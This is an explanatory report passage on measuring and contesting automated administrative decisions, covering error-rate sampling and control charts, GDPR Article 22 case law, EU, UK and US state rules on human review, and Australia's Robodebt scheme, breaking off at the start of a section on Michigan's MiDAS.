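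Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz partly blamed the vague instructions, because no national rule explained what a comprehensive check involved. The auditors wanted officials to request the necessary documents, ignore any minimum amounts, record their reasoning, and not accept a claim just because it was plausible. They also criticised the tax authority for focusing its analysis mainly on the average extra tax from the random cases, because officials cannot tell from an average why an assessment was wrong. The authority replied that it had trained its staff since most of these cases and that officials were already changing more assessments.

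Training seems to be a weak remedy for poor handling of random cases. In Bavaria, the tax authority's own inspectors found fault with the handling of 34% of 349 random cases from 2018 to 2020. The audit office examined 20 random cases itself and criticised the handling of 16, although these came from a review of one kind of deduction and may not be typical. It concluded that attempts to make officials more aware of the issue had failed, and recommended considering the approach of North Rhine-Westphalia, where some tax offices give the random cases to a separate quality unit.

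According to the follow-up report, Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), Bavaria's finance ministry decided against such units because there was no evidence from across the states that they improved the work. The auditors replied that such evidence could hardly exist because only North Rhine-Westphalia had the units. The ministry then covered the subject at a conference and in training courses, and by June 2025 the auditors considered their concerns largely met. The report contains no new measurement of how thoroughly officials check random cases, so it is unclear whether the second round of training worked better than the first.

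Even without a trial, there is a good argument for having a separate unit do the random checks. An official with a pile of returns to finish gains nothing from spending an afternoon on one that the software has classified as harmless. Staff whose whole job is to examine random cases have no other work competing for that time.

### How Medicare's error rate doubled

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, pays most bills from doctors and hospitals without anyone reading the medical records first. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, therefore reviews a random sample of claims every year. Its reviewers request the records from whoever submitted the bill, who normally has 45 days to send them, and check whether the payment followed the rules.

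CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* explains that CMS stratifies the sample, drawing separately from different groups of claims, as the benefits office did with refusals and approvals. In fiscal 2025, the overall rate of improper payments was 6.55%, or $28.83 billion, but the rate for wheelchairs, artificial limbs and similar equipment was 24.12%. Equipment accounts for only about 2% of the spending, so the overall rate alone would have hidden the high rate for equipment. Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026) reports that the overall rate rose to 7.32% in fiscal 2026.

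An improper payment is not necessarily an error in the sense used here. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that, for most improper payments across the agency's programmes, missing documents left the reviewer unable to tell whether the payment was right. In Medicaid, insufficient documentation accounted for 77% of improper payments.

The benefits office would face the same choice with claimants who never send their payslips. If 50 of its 1,000 sampled claims remained unresolved, counting them as errors rather than as correct would raise the error rate by five percentage points, much more than the sampling margin of 1.2 points. The office would do best to report unresolved claims separately.

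The standard reviewers apply can greatly change the error rate they find. CMS reported an error rate of 7.5% for equipment claims in fiscal 2006. According to Home Health & Hospice Week's *Firestorm Erupts When CMS Lowballs DME Error Rate*, the health department's inspector general found that CMS had verbally told its contractor to apply less stringent criteria, and that the rate should have been 28.9%.

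For fiscal 2008, a second contractor, Palmetto, reviewed 250 of the equipment claims again. It found errors in 175 of them, while the first contractor had found errors in 23, according to the trade magazine HomeCare. When the first contractor rechecked the claims, it accepted only 17 more errors. A few careless readings can't explain the gap between 9% and 70%. Palmetto said most of the claims lacked sufficient proof that the patient needed the equipment, so the two contractors apparently disagreed about how much proof a claim required. HHS OIG's *Independent Contractor's Review of Durable Medical Equipment Claims* concluded that the results gave no assurance that the published error rate was accurate.

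CMS then adopted a stricter method. Its *Medicare Fee for Service 2009 Improper Payments Report* (2009) gives an overall rate of 7.8%, up from 3.6% the year before, and the agency attributes the increase to better measurement and a more complete count. Without that explanation, anyone comparing the two figures would think that Medicare's payment errors had roughly doubled. If the benefits office tightened its standard, it could avoid this confusion by having reviewers judge one year's sample under both the old and the new rules.

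### When a state pays for its own errors

In SNAP, the American food assistance programme, states check a sample of households' cases every month, about 50,000 a year in total. Federal staff then review about half of these again, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*. When a state finds an overpayment or underpayment, it must correct the household's benefits.

Congress has tied states' costs to the results. Grocery Dive reports that from fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, states with a payment error rate above 6% will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of their residents' benefits. A state that hands out $2 billion a year would owe at least $100 million. The national rate is well above 6%, so many states risk having to pay.

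A penalty like this encourages states to make fewer mistakes, but it also rewards them for finding fewer of the ones they make. A state can lower its measured error rate without falsifying any files by rechecking only the cases in which a reviewer found an error. Some of those findings will turn out to be wrong, and nobody will discover the errors that the first reviewer missed. In Utah's prescription trial, a second opinion on only the disputed renewals raised the agreement figure in the same way.

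In 2017, Virginia, Wisconsin and Alaska paid to settle allegations by the US Justice Department that they had biased their food assistance reviews to report lower error rates, at a time when low rates could earn a state a bonus. The main protection against such bias is a second review by federal staff, provided that they choose cases regardless of what the state found.

Chance also matters more when money depends on a threshold. Suppose a state's true error rate is 5.5% and it reviews 1,000 cases. Even if the rate were a simple share of cases, the state would have roughly a one in four chance of measuring above 6%. States can reduce this risk when the new rule starts by choosing between their rates for fiscal 2025 and 2026. The state in this example would exceed the threshold in both years only about 6% of the time.

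The benefits office has no such penalty, but the people who run its random check, like those who run promotion tests, should not report to the manager who bought the software.

### Charts that detect a decline

With an annual sample, the office might not notice a decline until up to a year after it begins. The office could instead check 100 randomly chosen decisions every month and plot the number of errors on a chart. The monthly sample planned for the last phase of Utah's trial would provide suitable data for such a chart.

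At an error rate of 3.6%, the office should expect three or four errors a month, but two or seven would not be unusual. A simple control chart therefore sets an upper limit, commonly three standard deviations above the average. Here, ten or more errors in one month would trigger an alarm. If the software's error rate doubled to 7.2%, the chance of an alarm would be only about 18% each month, and the office would wait between five and six months for one on average.

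The simple chart is slow because it treats each month separately. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total across months. Each month the office adds the new errors to the previous total and subtracts an allowance, in this case five. If the result is below zero, the office resets it to zero. An alarm is triggered when the total reaches seven.

| Month | Errors in 100 decisions | Running total |
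|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 0 |
| February | 5 | 0 |
| March | 7 | 2 |
| April | 8 | 5 |
| May | 7 | 7 (alarm) |

Three bad months in a row set off the alarm, although no month came near ten errors. While the error rate stays at 3.6%, the allowance is larger than the usual number of errors, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the rate doubles, the total rises by about two a month, and the alarm goes off after about four months on average. Both charts would give a false alarm less than once in 20 years. The office could lower the alarm level to react sooner, but it would then get more false alarms.

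An alarm means only that reviewers are finding more errors. The software may have become worse, the office may have hired a stricter reviewer, or the claims may have become harder. Medicare's rate would have set off an alarm on any such chart in 2009. To check whether the reviewers have changed, the office can include a few old claims with known answers every month and see whether reviewers suddenly fault more of those too.

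Accuracy can also decline in only one group of decisions. If errors doubled only among refusals, the overall error rate would rise from 3.6% to 5.6%, and the chart would take longer to show the change. A separate chart for refusals would show it sooner, as long as the office sampled enough refusals each month.

### Rare and severe harm

Suppose that an office decides 100,000 claims a year, and that five claimants a year lose their homes because the software wrongly refused them. A random sample of 1,000 claims has only about a 5% chance of including at least one of the five, and a sample of 5,000 has a 23% chance. If the office finds no such case among 1,000 claims, it can rule out only rates above 0.3%, or 300 claimants a year. To be fairly sure of including one of the five, it would have to check almost half of all its claims.

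For harm like this, it makes more sense to start with the harm and trace it back to the decision. The office could ask courts and homelessness services to report evictions that followed a refusal, and investigate every one. Such reports can't give an error rate, for the same reasons that complaints can't, but a single case may be enough to expose a fault. The office could then search the whole database for claims with the same fault, as it did with the doubled wages.

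The agency can also test the software on invented claims with unusual combinations of facts, such as a tenant with three employers and a court date, to find errors before they harm anyone. It can also decide not to rely on the software for some claims, however rarely the software is wrong. For example, if a claimant has already received an eviction notice, a person could check any proposed refusal before it goes out.

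## The legal right to contest an automated decision

A random check will probably miss the cook's claim, so to get the refusal changed, the cook has to make the office review it. Whether the cook has a legal right to a review depends on the country, whether a public body or a company made the decision, and how much a person was involved in it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which took effect in 2018. It covers decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Even a program that only compares a wage with an income limit can make such a decision. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection authorities give the denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. Article 22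 would therefore apply if the benefits office refused the cook's claim for help with the rent without any human involvement.

An organisation may make such decisions in only three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- A law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to state their view, contest the decision and have a human at the organisation intervene. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

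The benefits office would normally rely on a law that authorises the decision. Article 22 itself guarantees less in that case, because it leaves the safeguards to that law instead of listing the three rights. The GDPR's preamble says that the safeguards should include the same rights, but a preamble only guides interpretation. The cook would therefore have to check national law for these rights.

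National safeguards differ. Germany's Fiscal Code lets taxpayers use a field on the tax return to explain why an official should handle their case. Filling in the field takes the return out of fully automatic assessment, so an official handles the case before the decision rather than after it. France allows some fully automated administrative decisions but does not let an authority decide an administrative appeal by software alone. Its constitutional court also ruled in 2018 that authorities may not base decisions solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control, because the authority must be able to explain the decision.

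Regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. Actual fines have been much smaller. In 2021 Italy's regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because its riders had no proper way to get human intervention or contest its algorithms' decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit and the company did not adequately explain why.

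### When a score counts as the decision

Often one organisation computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

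In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's reading. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on the finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. It also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could demand an explanation only from the lender, which would usually not know how the score worked.

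The court also settled an older dispute by ruling that Article 22 is a prohibition rather than a right that people have to invoke. An organisation that makes a decision covered by the article without one of the three justifications therefore breaks the law, even if nobody complains.

SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, but the same reasoning can apply when an organisation's own staff follow its software. Austria's public employment service planned to sort jobseekers by their computed chances of finding work and leave the final decision to counsellors. A few weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the country's highest administrative court held that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether it did.

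"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. A high rate of agreement does not by itself prove that reviewers follow the software, so a court would have to ask how the reviewers reach their decisions.

### What the organisation must explain

A person who doesn't know why the software refused them can hardly contest the refusal. For decisions under Article 22, the GDPR therefore entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the agency's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough.

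The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach this result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either well enough to use it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

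"Your income exceeds the limit" would not help the cook much, but "we would have approved your claim if your March wage had been half the recorded figure" would show where the mistake is. The court likewise reasoned that people need an explanation in order to state their view and contest the decision.

Such an explanation describes how the result depends on the data, so it can reveal a wrong wage in the data but may not reveal that the software uses the wrong wage limit. An organisation can also choose which changes to mention. If the office told the cook only that a larger household would have qualified, the statement could be true but unhelpful.

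If the organisation believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court rather than simply refuse. The regulator or court then weighs the two sides' interests. Under the ruling, national law also may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

### Uber, Ola and token reviewers

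The rights in Article 22 depend on the word "solely", which gives organisations a reason to argue that a person was involved in a decision. Uber argued this after drivers sued it in Amsterdam for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud. Its software had flagged the drivers, but Uber said that a specialist team then investigated. Two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account, and a third decided if they disagreed. A district court accepted this in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

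The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers to hear their side. On paper, Uber's procedure resembled the third-reviewer rule that did best in the earlier comparison, but three reviewers add nothing if they all defer to the same fraud signal.

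In related rulings on the same day, the court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers more about the companies' automated decisions, including Ola's fraud scores and deductions from drivers' pay. The drivers had built their cases on requests for their own data (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). They did not get the information immediately after winning. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not meeting its obligations to two of them.

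### The test of meaningful human involvement

The Amsterdam ruling applied an idea regulators had already set out. In the 2018 guidelines, the EU's authorities state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

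The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers must interpret and weigh up the system's recommendation, consider the available data, and take other relevant factors into account. They must be actively involved and able to go against the system in practice as well as on paper.

At the benefits office, this comes down to four questions:

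- *Power:* Can reviewers approve a claim that the software wants to refuse, without needing a manager's permission or fearing a reprimand?
- *Information:* Do they see the payslips, or only the wage record that the software used?
- *Time:* Do they have long enough to ring an employer when the record looks odd?
- *Competence:* Could they decide the claim without the software?

An office with two employees for 100,000 claims would struggle to show that they have enough time to review each one. The screeners in Allegheny County would do well on information but less well on power, because they needed a supervisor's approval to close a top-risk case.

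The test concerns reviewers' working conditions more than their results. A reviewer can have all four and still catch only 30% of errors, as the medical experiments described earlier suggest. An organisation that wants to defend its review in court would do well to record which documents reviewers opened and how many planted errors they caught, because these records would be much better evidence than a signature on every file.

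The legal consequences of human oversight also depend on when the person is involved. Someone who approves a decision in advance can take part in making it, but someone who checks a sample afterwards does not, however careful the check. A supervisor who could have vetoed a decision but did nothing has probably not taken part either, since the decision took effect by itself. Under selective referral, the office's 10,000 referred claims may get a human decision, while the other 90,000 are solely automated.

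In staged autonomy, the benefits office's decisions become solely automated when it moves from approving them in advance to reviewing all of them afterwards. In the EU, the office would need a law authorising such decisions before it could pass the gate to that stage.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The EU may soon change Article 22. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's digital laws on 19 November 2025. One would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement of when organisations may make such decisions. It would keep the three permitted situations but make it easier for organisations to rely on a contract.

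At present, a lender whose staff could assess loan applications may find it hard to argue that automation is "necessary" for the contract. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, which would remove that difficulty because a decision could count as necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The explanatory text adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

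The Council, which represents the member states, deleted the whole amendment from its February 2026 draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft*. It had feared that the amendment could make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions in contractual settings. In April, the Council restored a narrower version in a second draft. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), this version keeps the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. But its explanatory text again states that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it.

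A fourth draft in June did not change this part (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) does not mention Article 22 in its summary of the main points, which suggests that the compromise drew little attention at the end.

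The change is not yet law. The bill was still before the European Parliament in mid-November, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree.

The change would matter to lenders and other companies, but hardly to the benefits office, which relies on a law rather than a contract. It would preserve the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. It might make token review less attractive, since a lender that may openly automate its decisions has less need for someone to click "approve". But the lender would still have to explain its decisions and let applicants contest them, and it could still use a token reviewer to avoid both duties.

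Another part of the package could do more harm to people who want to contest decisions. The Commission's version would let organisations refuse requests for personal data from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company might try to use this against a driver who wants evidence for a pay dispute. The Council's February draft required the organisation to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. By June the drafts included an alternative, in brackets, under which reasonable grounds for believing this would be enough. The Council's presidency warned that this lower burden of proof could affect people's exercise of their rights.

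Turki reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) argues in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that even if the rights survive, workers may find violations harder to prove when companies have to record and disclose less.

### The AI Act and platform work

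Two newer EU laws cover decisions that software supports as well as those it makes alone. The AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many that assess benefit claims, creditworthiness and job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

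The Act also lets a person ask for an explanation if an organisation has used a high-risk system's output to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human reviewed the decision. The Act does not give the person a right to contest the decision or get a new one, but they can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems.

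The European Parliament approved a delay to these protections in June 2026, and Clubic's *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage* confirms that the amendment is now in force. According to *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used for employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products as a safety component. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk classification and will probably be of little use before those rules apply.

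The AI Act may also not cover the software that refused the cook, because the Act's definition of AI excludes simple programs that only carry out rules written by people. A program that compares a wage with a limit could therefore be outside the AI Act but still subject to the GDPR.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Ponce Del Castillo writes that it adds more specific protections to those in the GDPR, including human oversight and human review of decisions that automated systems make or support. A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the company must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

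The directive also protects the reviewers. They must have the authority to override the system, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Fear of such punishment is one reason reviewers hesitate, and the GDPR does not mention it. Uber's drivers would have had a simpler case under these rules, because they could have asked for a review without first proving that the original review was a sham. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to know how companies will apply it.

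### The UK permits more and defines the test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The main change is that organisations may now make most significant decisions solely by automated means, without a contract, a special law or consent. The older restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. Organisations also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes such as crime prevention, as their basis for using personal data in significant, solely automated decisions.

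Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires an organisation that makes a significant, solely automated decision about someone to inform them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply whatever the legal basis for the decision. A benefits claimant refused automatically in Britain would therefore have a clearer right to contest the refusal than one in the EU, whose safeguards would depend on the law authorising the decision. The UK is less strict than the EU about which decisions software may make and mainly regulates what happens afterwards.

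British law also defines a solely automated decision in statute, as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful. Clear categories could help both organisations and claimants, but a minister could also declare a cursory review sufficient and so remove the safeguards from many decisions at once.

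### Colorado and California

The United States has no general federal right to contest automated decisions. Some states restrict AI denials by health insurers, and Colorado and California have broader rules.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, covers technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. A decision can therefore still be covered even if a human signs off on it. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask for human review, but only to the extent commercially reasonable. The state's earlier AI law, from 2024, provided for human review on appeal where "technically feasible".

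The new condition changes the question from whether a company can review a decision to whether the review is worth its cost. A bank could hardly claim that rechecking a refused mortgage is unreasonable, but a tenant-screening company that charges a few dollars per report might, even though a wrong report can keep someone from getting a home. A test based on the company's costs can leave out the person's loss, which the earlier referral formula includes as *L*. Much will depend on how the attorney general, who enforces the law, interprets the phrase.

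California's privacy regulator requires companies to let people opt out in advance of having software make significant decisions about them in finance, housing, education, employment or health care. A company doesn't have to offer this choice if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The company chooses which of the two to offer. Companies that already use such software have until January 2027 to comply.

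A company has good reason to prefer appeals to opt-outs, because it would have to set up a separate human process for everyone who opted out, while only some of the people it refuses will appeal. For applicants, an opt-out can prevent harm that an appeal can only repair. But applicants who do not expect a mistake have little reason to opt out, and will value the appeal more once they are refused.

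Some job applicants may get neither, because employers have a separate exception. It applies if the employer uses the software only to assess how well people would do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

California's definition of human involvement is unusually precise. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the software counts as having replaced the human. But the rules apply only to companies above a certain size or with large amounts of personal data, so they would not help someone refused by a public benefits office.

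| Law | Trigger | Remedy | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, stating one's view, contesting; for decisions authorised by law, that law's safeguards | Data protection authorities, courts |
| EU AI Act (high-risk rules from December 2027) | Significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, even with a human involved | Explanation only | AI supervisory authorities |
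| Platform Work Directive (due in national law December 2026) | Decision that an automated system makes or supports | Explanation, human review, correction or compensation | Data protection and labour authorities, courts |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention, contesting | ICO, courts |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Important decision that technology materially influences | Human review if commercially reasonable | Attorney general |
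| California privacy rules (compliance from January 2027) | Significant decision without qualified human involvement | Opt-out, or appeal to a human instead | Privacy regulator, attorney general |

### How a reviewer can take away a right

The GDPR, the British law and the Californian rules all give people these rights only when no human was sufficiently involved in the decision. An organisation that adds a reviewer whose involvement barely meets the legal standard may therefore not have to explain the software's logic to the person or review the decision again, even if the reviewer catches very few errors.

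Requiring human review could lead the benefits office to wrongly refuse more people and leave them with fewer legal safeguards. If the software decided alone, it would wrongly refuse 2,000 people a year, all of whom could use whatever safeguards the law attaches to automated decisions. If the office's usual reviewers had to approve every claim, the number would rise to 2,184, and none of these people would have those safeguards if a court accepted the review as meaningful.

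Someone refused a public benefit can usually appeal under social security law, whether a person or a computer made the decision. A gap in the right to contest automated decisions is more serious for someone turned down by a bank, landlord or employer, because there may be no other procedure for getting the decision reconsidered.

The person affected also has trouble finding out whether their decision counts as solely automated. A refusal letter looks the same whether the reviewer spent twenty minutes on the file or two seconds. The right to have the logic explained is guaranteed only for solely automated decisions, so someone may need the explanation to prove that they are entitled to it. Uber's drivers overcame this obstacle because the appeal court expected Uber to show that its human review was real, and Uber could not. If other courts do the same, organisations that keep no records of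 how their reviewers work will run a considerable risk of losing such cases.

The SCHUFA ruling also narrows the gap, because involving a human later does not exempt an organisation from the rules on automated decisions if the score largely determines the outcome. But the ruling does little about strong automation bias. A reviewer who has the payslips, the time and the authority but still defers to the software outwardly looks meaningfully involved, so a legal test based on working conditions will rarely detect the problem.

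Colorado's law and the two newer EU laws largely avoid the problem by also covering decisions that software only influences or supports. An organisation then gains nothing by adding a token reviewer, and the person affected does not have to prove that the review was not genuine. The drawback is that software plays some part in nearly every decision a bank or large employer makes, so lawmakers have to limit the burden in some other way. The AI Act gives people only an explanation, Colorado lets companies weigh the cost, and the Platform Work Directive protects only one group of workers.

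## How an appeal to a human works, from notice to remedy

A legal right to contest the refusal helps the cook only if the benefits office has a procedure that can correct the decision. The procedure has nine steps, and a gap at any one can make the others useless.

| Step | What the office does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells the cook that software refused the claim and how to appeal | The cook misses the deadline |
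| Reasons | Says that the recorded March wage exceeds the limit | The cook doesn't know what to dispute |
| Access to the data | Shows the cook the wage record | The cook can't see that it counts two months' pay as one |
| Filing | Accepts appeals online, by phone or on paper | The cook gives up |
| Suspension | Holds off the effect while the appeal runs | The cook wins after losing the flat |
| Fresh reviewer | Gives the payslips to someone new who can approve the claim | The office confirms its own mistake |
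| Reasoned answer | Explains which evidence settled the appeal | The cook can't judge whether to go to a tribunal |
| Remedy | Pays the arrears and corrects the wage record | The software refuses the cook's next claim too |
| Search for others | Looks for the same fault in other claims | Other claimants stay wrongly refused |

Organisations can easily neglect to give notice, because people who don't know that software decided their case won't complain about it. Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 federal agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

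The reasons given for a decision have to be specific. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a fine that Sweden's data protection authority imposed on the payments company Klarna in 2022. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data behind its credit decisions, such as contact and financial information, but not the circumstances that would always lead to a refusal.

Suspension is simple for a debt, because the agency only has to stop collecting. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends this for disputed benefit debts unless the law expressly allows collection. Suspending the cook's refusal is harder, because the office would have to pay a claim it believes is invalid and might never recover the money. The office could limit such payments to claimants who face eviction.

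An appeal needs new evidence as well as a new reviewer. If the office's usual reviewers decided appeals from the same file, they would catch 30% of the errors, so 70 of every 100 wrongly refused claimants who appealed would lose again.

Reviewers also need the power to change the result. In November 2025, Australia mandated a tool that sets older people's care funding from information gathered by human assessors. The assessors could not override it, even when it cut support for people whose health had worsened. iTnews reports that the health department received 834 requests for internal review. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the government's eventual fix covers only "clearly incorrect" results.

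Organisations have the least reason to take the last step, since the appellant already has what they wanted. Suppose the fault in the cook's wage record affects 50 claims and only the cook appeals. The other 49 stay wrong unless the office searches for them.

### Robodebt: disproving an average

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but Robodebt used annual income figures from the tax office. When it had no better data, it treated people as having earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have earned A$13,000 while on the benefit and reported none of it. An expert who advised the Royal Commission explains on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this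 error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had reason to expect this. According to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from manual calculations.

People who received a notice had to find payslips, sometimes years old, to show that the average was wrong. A lawyer told the legal magazine LSJ that the scheme had in effect shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a Royal Commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private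 debt collectors, who earned a commission on what they recovered.

Recipients could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. This route often worked for those who used it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate using fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain but had been leaving recipients to provide.

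The department did not appeal. One of its own lawyers had found no legal error in the ruling. The department followed such rulings only as far as was convenient and went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not learn of them. An appeal by the department would have made the argument public. According to The Canberra Times, the tribunal doubted debts based on averaging in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114 without considering whether the law allowed it.

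The rulings did not even reach the people who handled internal reviews. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of these reviews admitted never reading a 2017 finding that the debts were not legally enforceable. The Royal Commission concluded that "the availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression" on a failure of this kind.

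The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, and only when it faced a court case. Earlier that year a recipient, Deanna Amato, had challenged her debt, and the government's barrister had advised that it had no properly arguable defence. The Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, had also found the method unlawful. Recipients launched a class action on the day the government announced the change, and the scheme closed in June 2020. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, not counting most of the compensation.

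The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. This includes A$1.76 billion in cancelled or refunded debts, A$112 million from a first settlement and A$475 million from a second. The Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each.

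Recipients can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says payments after individual assessment should start in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 may therefore wait 12 years for full compensation. Payment cannot repair all of the harm. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

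Australia has been slower to change the rules. In 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review. It also addressed the step that failed most clearly, recommending that the agency identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal publish such rulings.

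The government has consulted on a framework, and in 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one. In September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would require notice, human override of high-risk decisions and a right to fast review. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

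Individual officials have faced some consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026).

### MiDAS: fraud findings without a hearing

Unlike Robodebt's appeals, which failed mainly at the last step, Michigan's failed at the first. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the agency also applied it to earlier claims, some dating back to 2007.

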